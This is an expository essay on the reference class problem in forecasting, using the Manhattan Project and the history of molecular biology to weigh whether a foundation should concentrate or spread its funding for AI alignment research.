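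Hanson argued that some kinds of argument tend to be weak, that people should treat them warily, especially when the weakness is easy to miss, and that pointing this out does not end debate. Another commenter agreed and thought it was helpful of Hanson to say which arguments were most likely to sway him. Yudkowsky did not object to the point in that form, but he still disliked the 2008 passage because it made anyone who relied on an inside view look vain. He complained that people could talk about his arguments but would lose prestige if they took them seriously.

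Hanson seems right that a warning of this kind is legitimate, since it leaves the other person free to show that the argument is strong. One commenter said that how much to discount the argument is an empirical question, and doubted that the research on optimism justified much of a discount outside traditional forecasting situations. That is a fair reading of the evidence from student essays and tram lines.

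The discussion also produced a new example of the problem, contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was previous examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why it was not the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would suggest extremely peaceful aliens. He added that Hanson argued in roughly this way when he predicted that AIs would trade with people. Both men knew how hard it is to choose a class, and they still found different classes obvious.

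People can also use the word "tennis" to dismiss an argument. In a later debate Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared future AI with Google Maps, which gives advice and leaves the user to act on it. Yudkowsky worried that the discussion was heading for reference class tennis, and one reader objected that the phrase seemed to be just a slur on the other side's argument. Yudkowsky's explanation partly supported this objection. He described a game in which everyone has a different favourite class, the new case resembles the cited cases less than they resemble one another, and the person citing them tries to shut down objections. Another reader pointed out that, by this definition, anyone who plays is reasoning badly. The accuser therefore has to show that the comparison is bad before using the label, which then adds little. The term can also be used without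 blame, to mean a dispute that no shared rule can settle.

### The reference class problem

The lack of a shared rule is an old problem in the philosophy of probability. In 1866 the English logician John Venn observed that every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He asked how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis was to live to sixty-one. An insurer who classes him with other Englishmen of fifty will get a much higher probability than one who classes him with other tuberculosis patients. The reference class problem is that a case's probability depends on which class someone chooses, because the classes it belongs to have different frequencies.

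The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a long-run frequency, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If an insurer has good records on fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, it should use those instead of the figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen in general. The rule makes sense when one class sits inside another and the smaller one still has plenty of members.

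But Reichenbach set no threshold for "reliable". Suppose the adviser narrows his 40 programmes to the 12 whose budgets resembled the foundation's, and finds that 6 of them succeeded. His estimate rises from 35 to 50 per cent. If he narrows the list again, to programmes whose goals were as uncertain as those of alignment research, he may have 3 left. He could stop at 40, 12 or 3 programmes and claim to be following Reichenbach each time.

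The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. A fifty-year-old woman who has diabetes and races bicycles belongs to two such classes. In this invented example, a hospital registry covers 10,000 people her age with diabetes, of whom 1,000 had a heart attack within ten years. A cycling federation has records on 5,000 racing cyclists her age, of whom 100 had a heart attack in the same span. Her risk is 10 per cent based on the registry and 2 per cent based on the federation's records.

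Suppose 50 people are on both lists, but nobody has matched the names. Anywhere from none to all of those 50 could have had a heart attack, since 50 is less than both 1,000 and 100. So the two rates are compatible with any risk from 0 to 100 per cent for people like her.

Splitting the difference at 6 per cent has no special justification. Exercise might protect people with diabetes so well that her risk is lower than both figures, or hard racing might be unusually dangerous for them. Records on ten times as many cyclists would make the 2 per cent more precise, but we still wouldn't know the risk for cyclists with diabetes until somebody matched the lists. The foundation's advisers have much the same problem if each has a success rate for a different class and few programmes belong to both. Later philosophers, including Henry Kyburg, wrote more elaborate rules for such conflicts, and statisticians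 have ways of pooling the rates.

A forecaster who stops treating probabilities as frequencies still has something to choose. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main interpretations of probability run into their own versions of the reference class problem.

| Interpretation | What a probability is | What the forecaster must choose |
|---|---|---|
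| Frequentist | How often an outcome occurs in a class | The class |
| Classical | The share of equally possible cases in which it occurs | How to divide up the possibilities |
| Logical | How strongly the evidence supports a claim | Which evidence to count, and the language for stating it |
| Propensity | The tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome | Which features define the set-up |
| Subjectivist | A person's degree of belief | Which known frequencies should guide the belief |

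Some versions of these theories avoid the problem. An extreme subjectivist, for example, accepts any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another, so they don't have to be based on any frequency. Hájek replied that such theories don't explain clearly why anyone should use probability as a guide to life. An adviser could be 90 per cent sure of his institute for no reason without breaking any rule, but the foundation would have no reason to listen to him.

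Hájek thought that part of the problem disappears if people treat every probability as conditional. The cyclist's risk is 10 per cent given that she has diabetes and 2 per cent given that she races, and the two statements do not conflict. He conceded that she still has to decide which figure to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly objects to a proposal to treat probabilities about individuals as degrees of belief, because the proposal leaves open which facts about the world ought to constrain those beliefs.

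*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions, though the tools cannot solve it for an individual one. For example, a hospital can check whether about one in ten of the patients it gave a 10 per cent risk of heart attack went on to have one. It can then repeat the check among the cyclists and among the smokers, and correct its method wherever the figures are off. The foundation cannot check its method this way because it has only one decision to make.

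### Whether causal reasoning escapes the problem

Yudkowsky preferred to give up the comparisons, because self-improving AI is new and differs in too many ways from both agriculture and the origin of life. He would instead reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions. Causal reasoning can be very strong. For example, physicists reject designs for perpetual motion machines because of the laws of thermodynamics, and would do so even if nobody had ever tried to build one.

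A causal model can also give a reason for preferring one class to another. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem by adapting the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality. A researcher maps which factors influence which others, then describes the case using only the factors that influence the outcome. The last letter of a forecaster's name has no influence on whether the forecast comes true, so the researcher can ignore the class of people whose names end in N.

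Such a model produces a figure for the cyclist. Suppose that 4 per cent of all fifty-year-olds have a heart attack within ten years. Racing multiplies that risk by 0.5, and diabetes multiplies it by 2.5, since it raises the risk from 4 to 10 per cent. If neither factor changes the effect of the other, her risk is 4 × 2.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

That improves on "anywhere from 0 to 100", but only because of assumptions that can't be checked using the two lists. Racing might not lower the risk at all if healthy people are simply more likely to take it up, and diabetes might change what hard exercise does to the heart. A doctor who finds the assumptions reasonable probably does so because other risk factors have combined in this way, or because she knows of studies on diabetes and gentler exercise. She is again comparing the new case with old ones, but now she is comparing particular parts of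 it.

Causal arguments about AI also use comparisons, with much less evidence to support them. To predict how fast an AI could improve itself, a forecaster needs some idea of whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Nobody had measurements of this in 2010, so any estimate had to draw on comparisons, such as with the evolution of brains or the history of computer programming. The concepts in these arguments depend on comparisons too. Yudkowsky defined his reference class by changes in "optimization", a word that covers natural selection, human engineering and whatever an AI would do. Anyone who doubts that these three belong together will also doubt a causal model that treats them as one kind of process.

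One reader joked that Yudkowsky had found a way to win at reference class tennis while pretending not to play, since he had put AI in the class of things that people understand best by discussing the details and ignoring precedent. Another asked whether weak causal predictions do any better than chance. Hanson was sceptical, but said he would defer to systematic data on how accurate the predictions from different styles of analysis had been. He admitted that this was an outside view of which view to trust.

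Causal reasoning can break one large comparison into smaller ones that people have a better chance of checking, though it doesn't get rid of the reference class problem. The adviser's claim that his institute would resemble the Manhattan Project is too broad to check. But he might explain that a director can move researchers off a failing method within weeks, while twenty grant holders would each carry on until the money ran out. His colleague could then ask for records of how long directors and grant holders have persisted with failing methods, which many fields could supply. She may find that directors also abandon good methods quickly. They could still disagree about whether anyone can recognise a failing method in alignment research early enough for the director's speed to matter. Records from programmes where failure was obvious would not help them much with that question.

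## The argument from the Manhattan Project

Even without a success rate, the foundation's first adviser can make a respectable argument from the Manhattan Project if he explains why it succeeded and why the same thing would work again. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Manhattan Project was concentrated.
2. It succeeded quickly because it was concentrated.
3. Alignment research resembles it in the respects that made concentration work.
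4. Therefore the foundation should concentrate alignment research.

The argument works only if "concentrated" means the same thing in every line. If the Manhattan Project concentrated its money and authority but tried many technologies, its success is no reason to back a single alignment method.

### What the project concentrated and what it spread out

The adviser is right about the goal, the authority and the money. The American government wanted a usable atomic bomb before the war ended, and in September 1942 the Army put an engineer, Leslie Groves, in charge of the whole effort. Gosling (2010) reports in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, that Groves made all his decisions with that deadline in mind. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, President Roosevelt approved the programme on information relayed by one science administrator, Vannevar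 Bush, and apparently consulted nobody else.

Spending rose sharply after the government committed to the project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the government spent about $15 million in the three years before Groves took over and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. By 1944 the project was spending $2.5 million a day on average, so every six days it spent as much as it had in those first three years. At its peak it employed over 125,000 people.

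The technical approach was different. Physicists had discovered at the end of 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium atom. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. In a large enough lump of the right material, this chain reaction becomes an explosion. One suitable material was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier. Scientists had to separate the two using this difference in weight, and Gosling describes four ways they hoped to do it.

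| Method | How it separates the uranium | Early verdict | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spins a gas so that the lighter part collects near the centre | Many scientists' favourite | Cancelled in November 1942 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Pushes a gas through a porous barrier, which lighter molecules cross more readily | Promising but very expensive | Middle stage of production |
| Electromagnetic | Bends a stream of charged atoms with a magnet, the lighter ones more sharply | Far too slow: one instrument would need 27,000 years to make a gram | Last stage of production |
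| Thermal diffusion | Puts a liquid between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter part gathers near the hot wall | Not worth pursuing | First stage of production |

Early judgments of the methods were unreliable. Anyone choosing a single method in 1940 would probably have chosen the centrifuge, which received much of the early money but produced nothing for the wartime bombs. In 1941 the MAUD Committee, a British group that studied whether a bomb was possible, recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other three. In the autumn of 1942 the American research committee considered putting everything into the electromagnetic method, which the physicist Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, but James Conant, a senior science administrator, persuaded his colleagues not to.

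Conant had already explained his reasons to Bush that spring. The methods looked equally promising, he wrote, but unforeseen delays could easily make one of them six months or a year slower than another. If they discarded two or three right away, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". In May 1942 the committee recommended pursuing every method still under consideration because it could not identify a front-runner. The rankings kept changing. In November the committee gave gaseous diffusion a lower priority than the electromagnetic plant, but within weeks a team of outside reviewers ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence could make enough uranium to matter.

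The project also paid for a route that did not require separating uranium. In a nuclear reactor, some of the plentiful uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Chemists can extract plutonium relatively easily because it is chemically different from uranium. But almost nothing was known about plutonium, so the project's leaders treated this route as a backup. In late 1942, one expert was 99 per cent confident that the leading plan for producing plutonium would work and another gave it a 1 per cent chance, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of Groves's memoir. According to Ord, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

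The scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the bomb's design, followed the same policy. Their first choice was a gun that would fire one piece of fuel into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it can sustain a chain reaction. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, although everyone expected it to come too late for the war.

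A parallel approach means pursuing two or more distinct solutions to one task at once, when only one needs to succeed. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, presents the Manhattan Project as the classic example. Its leaders had good reason to be cautious, because they did not know how much fuel each bomb would need. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount, expecting an answer such as 25 or 50 per cent. They told him that they were probably right within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

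Other large military programmes did not work this way. *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2014) contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US Navy's submarine missile programme, whose managers focused on controlling the design process. An adviser who wants the foundation to choose one alignment method and carry it out on schedule should probably cite something other than the Manhattan Project.

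### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 the project had missed all its original delivery dates. The electromagnetic and gaseous diffusion plants had both had problems, and neither method had enriched uranium enough for a bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos were still waiting for material to test their designs.

In April the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Until then its scientists had worked with tiny samples made in a particle accelerator. Some plutonium atoms split by themselves, which physicists call spontaneous fission, and this happened five times as often in the new plutonium as in the old. The reactor had produced some plutonium-240 along with the plutonium-239 that the scientists wanted, and they had no practical way to remove it. The extra neutrons from these fissions would start the chain reaction before the gun had brought its two pieces together, so the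 bomb would fizzle. The scientists repeated their measurements until July and got the same result.

This left the project with a fuel that would not work in its main bomb design, which needed a different fuel that the project could not yet make.

Oppenheimer proposed a solution to the uranium problem in June. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on thermal diffusion for the Navy, independently of the Manhattan Project. His method could not enrich uranium to bomb grade, so it had seemed useless. Oppenheimer suggested using it only for the first step and feeding the slightly enriched uranium into the other plants. Groves hired an engineering firm and gave it 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

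The three methods had been rivals, but now they became stages of one process. According to Wellerstein, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23 per cent, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to an average of 84 per cent. Thermal diffusion made the smallest difference and cost only about 1 per cent of the project's budget, but it gave the more expensive plants a better starting material. Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route. They could be combined because every plant handled the same substance, so the output of one could go straight into the next.

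Saving the plutonium route was harder. In two weeks Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion, which had until then been a second priority. The explosives had to squeeze the plutonium evenly from every side at the same instant, which nobody had ever done. Gillier and Lenfle (2019) found in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that the implosion researchers lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an organisation ready for such work. Oppenheimer also stopped work on purifying plutonium for the gun, but in case the bad news was mistaken, he made sure that the laboratory could resume this work within the next month and lose no more than a month.

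The laboratory settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. The Americans dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches missed part of what the project's leaders did. The leaders combined options, moved people between them, and added one they had previously rejected, whereas the earlier writers described managers who start with a fixed list of options and later pick the best.

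### Whether concentration made it fast

Wellerstein notes that no other nuclear weapons programme has matched the Manhattan Project's three years from serious commitment to working bomb. Five powers worked on the bomb during the war, and Ord treats their efforts as something of a natural experiment, which could help explain why the project was so fast.

| Country | Government commitment | An obstacle | Result |
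|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from late 1942 | Overlooked the kind of chain reaction a bomb needs until the British explained it | Three bombs by summer 1945 |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Wrongly ruled out graphite for use in reactors | Joined the American project |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Made the same mistake about graphite and never discovered it | No working reactor |
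| Soviet Union | Low priority from 1941, about 20 scientists in 1943 | Considered only an inefficient reactor layout until its spies learned more | First bomb in 1949 |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, about 100 researchers | Had trouble getting uranium | No bomb |

Only the American government committed heavily, and only its programme produced a bomb during the war. This is good evidence that the job required an enormous amount of money. It is much weaker evidence for putting one person in charge. The United States had Groves, but it also had a huge economy that nobody was bombing, many of the best physicists who had fled Europe, and British research. No country spent $2 billion on the bomb through independent groups, so the adviser cannot learn from the comparison how that would have gone.

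Germany concentrated its resources on the V-2 rocket instead. By Ord's reckoning, it spent more on the V-2 than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. Army officials who reviewed the nuclear research in early 1942 thought a bomb was feasible but too expensive, risky and slow for a war they expected to win soon. Any count of concentrated weapons programmes would have to include the V-2, which worked but did not save Germany from defeat.

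Comparing the American programme with its own earlier years does not isolate the cause either, because spending rose more than a hundredfold, the country entered the war, and the Army took over construction. Central direction alone had achieved little. From 1939, one government committee coordinated the uranium research under Lyman Briggs, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards. Briggs filed away Britain's MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had responded. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have had a bomb during the war without British help, although Groves made contradictory statements about this.

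The Army's first director, Colonel James Marshall, was also slow. He put off buying land in Tennessee for the factories, while Groves moved to get it within two days of being appointed. Both men had the same job, so the difference was probably due partly to Groves himself. Wellerstein finds it plausible that Groves was the most indispensable person in the project. This helps the adviser's argument only if the foundation can tell in advance whether the director it hires will be more like Groves or Briggs.

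Urgency also explains much of how the project was run. Groves built full-size factories without building pilot plants first, and told his staff that if one method was good and another promising, they should build both. Lenfle thinks that with more time the leaders would probably have done more basic research before developing anything, so a director without a deadline might have spent the same money differently.

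The centrifuge is the clearest case of the central authority getting it wrong. In 1942 the engineering company Westinghouse was building a model that shook so badly that its parts kept failing, and planners estimated needing tens of thousands of machines. Groves and Conant recommended cancelling the work. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made the centrifuge practical with fairly minor changes that used existing engineering. According to Ord, it turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord blames the wartime teams for settling on a basic design too early and then only adjusting it.

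Groves may still have been right to cancel the centrifuge. He needed a bomb within about three years, and nobody has shown that a better centrifuge would have been ready in time. But thermal diffusion survived rejection because the Navy kept funding it, while the centrifuge had no comparable sponsor once Groves and Conant gave up on it.

Concentrated money was therefore necessary, and the deadline shaped how the leaders used it. Central direction probably helped a great deal in 1944, but its record before then was mixed. Luck also mattered, because a delay of a few more months could have meant no bomb before the war ended.

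### How closely alignment research resembles the project

By 1942 physicists knew the basics of the process they wanted to exploit, including that uranium atoms split, that the split released energy and neutrons, and roughly how a chain reaction would work. The science was still hard. The physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the official report on the project in 1945, recalled that equally able physicists had often made conflicting predictions, and called the subject more an art than a science. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction only in December 1942.

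Still, the uncertainty was mostly about quantities and engineering. Groves did not know whether he needed 10 pounds of fuel or 1,000, but he knew what the fuel had to do. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement about their problem.

The bomb project also had clear tests along the way. Its scientists could measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample or count the neutrons coming from a speck of plutonium. Before anyone had built a plutonium gun, the neutron counts showed that it would fail, and that early warning made Oppenheimer's reorganisation possible. The director of the foundation's institute would have much weaker evidence, because a test that catches every deceptive model today may still miss later ones.

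One problem during the war did look more like alignment. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. The scientists could not safely test this, so they relied on calculations that outsiders could not review because of secrecy. They concluded correctly that it would not happen. But in 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord thinks the authority to judge a danger that nobody could test should have been spread out in 1942, with a second team analysing Teller's problem separately and a further group looking for the strongest arguments against going ahead.

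Both the wartime leaders and today's alignment researchers could reasonably fear running out of time, but the leaders knew more about what they were racing. Even so, the deadline did not keep the project to its original purpose. The scientists had wanted a bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 the project's officials were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat, but they carried on and planned to use the bomb against Japan. A funder who gives an institute one goal and one deadline should likewise expect it to keep going if the reason for the goal disappears.

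The two efforts also need different resources. About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 8 per cent to scientific work. Ord separates "insight", the sudden progress that a few talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy. The government bought a great deal of grind, but more money could not have found it many more elite scientists. If alignment mostly needs insight, the foundation will get less from concentrating money than Groves did. The comparison would be closer if researchers found a method that worked and mainly needed computing time to apply it to larger systems.

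The foundation also has much less money. Even the $15 million of the early years was worth about $250 million in 2016 prices, by Ord's conversion, which is roughly ten times the foundation's £20 million. Groves could keep several expensive methods going because he had the money to build them all. A small institute that copied his authority without his budget might afford only one or two methods, a position he took care to avoid.

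Those early years may be the better comparison. By the time Groves took charge, scientists in many laboratories across several countries had discovered plutonium, identified the main ways of separating uranium and made the first serious estimates of how much fuel a bomb would need. The adviser could fairly answer that Briggs's committee wasted much of that time. But if Groves had been appointed in early 1939, he would not have known which factories to build. The adviser therefore has to explain why alignment research today looks more like the bomb project in late 1942 than in 1939.

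Ord thinks the project can offer useful hints about new technologies, including AI, but warns against relying too heavily on one case. He notes that AI is not itself a weapon, that companies may do much of the work, and that the world is not on the brink of total war.

### What a central authority made possible

The adviser can accept that the project tried many methods and still argue, with good reason, that it could do so only because one authority controlled the money and could see the whole effort. Lenfle agrees, and calls a powerful management structure indispensable to such a project. Someone has to know what each team is doing, understand how the methods might fit together, and have the power to stop one and expand another.

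The events of 1944 support him. Oppenheimer knew that the other plants could use slightly enriched uranium, and Groves could pay for a new factory at once and run it on steam from the power plant he had already built for gaseous diffusion. Independent laboratories competing for grants would have had little reason to combine their rival methods into stages of one process. They also could not have shifted most of their effort to implosion in two weeks, as Los Alamos did. One of a dozen separate teams might have worked on implosion, but it would probably have stayed small while the others tried to fix the gun design.

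This argument is stronger than the one the adviser began with, and it supports a different plan, in which one director has several methods, a large budget and the freedom to change her mind. That plan is closer to the institute with four teams than to a bet on a single approach. The argument also depends on the director being able to see which methods are failing, which was much easier for the wartime leaders than it would be for her.

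His colleague can point out that Groves's organisation did not supply everything he needed in 1944. Abelson's method was available because the Navy had supported it after the uranium committee turned it down. The MAUD report, which prompted the Americans to act in 1941, came from a separate programme in another country. In both cases, people outside the central authority had kept working on something it had rejected or ignored. Groves then had the power to build 21 copies of Abelson's plant in 90 days, which the Navy's small experimental team could not have done.

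## The argument from molecular biology and neural networks

The foundation's second adviser, who wants twenty unconnected grants, can also turn her examples into an argument. In molecular biology and in neural networks, she says, the decisive idea came from work that a central planner would not have chosen, and independent funders supported that work until it succeeded. Alignment research is as open now as those fields were then, so the foundation should spread its money.

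She argues for pluralism, so the history has to support having independent funders as well as varied approaches. If one funder paid for most of the successful approaches, the history supports a varied portfolio but gives no reason to avoid a single director.

### Three lines of work that met in 1953

In 1940 most biologists expected genes to be made of protein. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, which seemed varied enough to carry hereditary instructions. DNA has only four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and many chemists thought these repeated in a fixed order. Three lines of research that began largely separately changed this view.

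Biochemists supplied the earliest evidence. Oswald Avery began studying the pneumonia bacterium in 1913 at the Rockefeller Institute, a medical research institute in New York (Rockefeller University, 2000). Harmless pneumonia bacteria can turn dangerous when they take up material from dead dangerous ones. In 1944 Avery and two colleagues reported that this change still happened after they destroyed the protein in that material, but not after they destroyed the DNA. Erwin Chargaff at Columbia University then measured the DNA bases in several species and found that their proportions differed, which ruled out a fixed repeating order. But the amount of adenine (A) always roughly matched that of thymine (T), and guanine (G) roughly matched cytosine (C).

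Geneticists came to study DNA through phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück, a physicist, and Salvador Luria, a biologist, studied phages because they seemed to be about the simplest things that have genes, and they multiply within half an hour. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the protein of some phages with radioactive sulphur and the DNA of others with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages infect bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to knock off whatever remained outside the cells. Most of the DNA had entered the bacteria and most of the protein had not, which persuaded many people who had doubted Avery.

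The third line was X-ray crystallography. When X-rays pass through a material whose atoms repeat at regular distances, they scatter into a pattern that physicists can use to calculate those distances. William Astbury, who studied wool fibres at Leeds, published X-ray photographs of DNA in 1938. Rosalind Franklin at King's College London took much sharper ones in 1952. Her photographs indicated a spiral that made a full turn every 3.4 nanometres, with bases 0.34 nanometres apart, so each turn held ten bases.

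James Watson, a former student of Luria's, and Francis Crick, a physicist, worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge. Their first model, in late 1951, had three chains and was badly wrong. Lawrence Bragg, who ran the laboratory, told them to leave DNA to the group at King's. He let them resume early in 1953, after Linus Pauling, a chemist in California, had proposed his own three-chain model, which was also wrong. Using Franklin's measurements without her knowledge, they determined that DNA has two chains running in opposite directions. Watson then noticed that an A joined to a T has the same width as a G joined to a C, so both pairs fit inside a regular spiral. This pairing also explained Chargaff's ratios.

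It is hard to imagine a planner in 1935 choosing this combination of pneumonia, viruses and wool. The adviser can also cite Bragg's order, in which a director stopped the people who would later succeed. Bragg had sensible reasons, since their model was poor and another laboratory was already working on the problem. But Franklin was close to the answer herself, and Pauling would probably have corrected his mistake before long. With several teams at work, the discovery depended much less on any one of them.

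### How an experiment overtook the theorists

The structure of DNA did not explain how a sequence of four bases could specify 20 amino acids. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations (4²), while triplets give 64 (4³). The physicist George Gamow proposed a scheme in 1954, and some of the best-known scientists in the field joined a club he founded to work on the problem.

Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel published an especially elegant solution in 1957. They suggested that only some triplets mean anything, and that a reading that starts in the wrong place never produces one of them. Cells would then need no punctuation to mark where each triplet starts.

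This rules out AAA, because a cell could start reading AAAAAA in the wrong place and still find AAA. The same goes for the other three triplets made of a single repeated base, which leaves 60. These fall into 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG has a meaning, the sequence ACGACG also contains CGA and GAC in the wrong positions, so neither of them can have one. Each group can therefore have at most one meaningful triplet, which gives a maximum of 20, the same as the number of amino acids.

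The scheme was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, who did not belong to the club, broke open bacteria at the US National Institutes of Health and kept the contents that make protein. They added artificial RNA containing only uracil (U). RNA is a relative of DNA that cells use as a working copy, and it has U in place of T. When they tested amino acids with radioactive labels, the mixture made chains of only one, phenylalanine. So UUU stands for phenylalanine, although the scheme had ruled out triplets that repeat one letter. By 1966 biochemists had worked out the full code, in which 61 of the 64 triplets specify an amino acid.

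This is probably the adviser's best case. A committee that asked the most eminent people about the genetic code in 1960 would have heard a lot about mathematical schemes, but the answer came from biochemical experiments. However, this is better evidence for varied approaches than for independent funders. Nirenberg and Matthaei worked inside a large government agency, and the theorists, who needed little money, had no control over its budget. Other biochemists were close behind. Severo Ochoa's laboratory in New York could also make artificial RNA and soon joined the race to decipher the remaining triplets.

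### One funder behind several lines

The first adviser can cite molecular biology in support of his view. *A report on scientific branch creation*, a forum post recommending an essay on the subject, says that Warren Weaver basically created the field by funding it very early. Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and introduced the term "molecular biology" in 1938.

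The historian Lily Kay made a more scholarly version of this case in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993). According to AbeBooks' description, she argued that the field did not evolve at random, because leading scientists and the foundations that backed them systematically directed biology towards a vision of science and society they already had. Much of the book covers the Rockefeller Foundation and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Pauling worked.

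*The management of science* (Kohler, 1976) contrasts Weaver's approach with that of earlier Rockefeller officers, who concentrated money in universities through large grants and let them decide how to spend it. Weaver concentrated funding on applying the instruments of physics and chemistry to biology. He and his staff looked for suitable scientists, chose individual projects and often discreetly influenced their content.

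| What a funder can concentrate | Rockefeller boards in the 1920s | Weaver's early programme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stronger science teaching and research in general | A biology based on physics and chemistry |
| Authority | Universities decided how to use the grants | Weaver and his officers chose the projects |
| Money | One board gave 98% of its American science money to two institutions, another gave 98% to nine | 39 projects by the end of 1934, with typical grants of about $6,700 a year |
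| Technical approach | Left to the universities | Many instruments, organisms and problems |

The extreme concentration of money therefore came before Weaver. His own programme did favour some places, and the Rockefeller Archive Center lists major grants to Caltech and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. But 39 projects at about $6,700 each would have cost roughly $260,000 a year. Weaver mainly concentrated the goal and the authority to choose.

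His programme contributed to much of the work that led to the double helix. It supported Pauling and Astbury and paid for early biological research with radioactive labels, the technique that Hershey and Chase later used. Delbrück had come to the United States on a Rockefeller fellowship. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, names the Rockefeller Foundation as the main initial funder of the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick worked. The lines of research were diverse, but their funders were much less independent of one another than the second adviser assumes.

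Several scientists objected to Weaver's plan when the foundation reviewed it in 1934. Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory, asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute, warned that the plan would shut out some research and tempt scientists to switch to other work to get grants. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review, admitted that when a foundation announces an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions develop a zeal for it. So the 39 recipients may not have judged independently what mattered. Fosdick kept the programme but asked for a more careful choice of projects.

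Some later evidence supported Flexner. Kohler calls his institute a bastion of scientific individualism, where department heads pursued basic problems as they saw fit. Kay, in *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, describes how Flexner shaped American experimental biology through the people he hired during more than thirty years as director. Avery did his work on DNA at the institute. Rockefeller's fortune funded both this work and Weaver's programme, but Avery did not have to fit his research on bacteria into that programme.

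The record also doesn't suggest that Weaver foresaw DNA and planned for it. His predecessor, Herman Spoehr, favoured basic research useful to agriculture and forestry, and might have built a programme around it if he had not resigned in 1931. Weaver's first proposal included earth science, psychology and several branches of physical science. The foundation's president cut most of that, and the trustees ended the earth science programme in 1934. Until about 1935 Weaver also worked closely with the medical division on "psychobiology", and asked the trustees whether genetics might one day let people breed "superior men". Kohler thinks the shortage of money during the Depression helped by removing distractions, and he attributes the choice of fields to historical contingency.

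Some of Weaver's projects failed. The programme paid for research on a radiation that dividing cells supposedly emitted, but the radiation turned out not to exist. In 1936 Weaver listed the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch among the best evidence of his deeper influence on biology, but her theory of protein structure was wrong. He also conceded that much of his money had increased the quantity of research without changing its nature.

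### Whether Weaver deserves the credit

Historians have argued about the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology since 1982, when Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard account. García Deister (2011) describes the dispute in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada*. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was among the steadiest funders of the life sciences and that it sped up the use of physical techniques. But she argued that it had helped physicists to colonise biology and had not played an important part in creating molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s.

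Four historians, Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst, replied to Abir-Am in 1984. Yoxen and Fuerst gave ideas a larger role than she did. Yoxen thought the foundation had tried to change what counted as an explanation in biology by selecting problems and methods and coordinating the results. Fuerst argued that physics had defined the new field's problems as well as supplying its tools. Abir-Am answered that they were wrong to assume the foundation's philosophical leanings had carried over into its funding.

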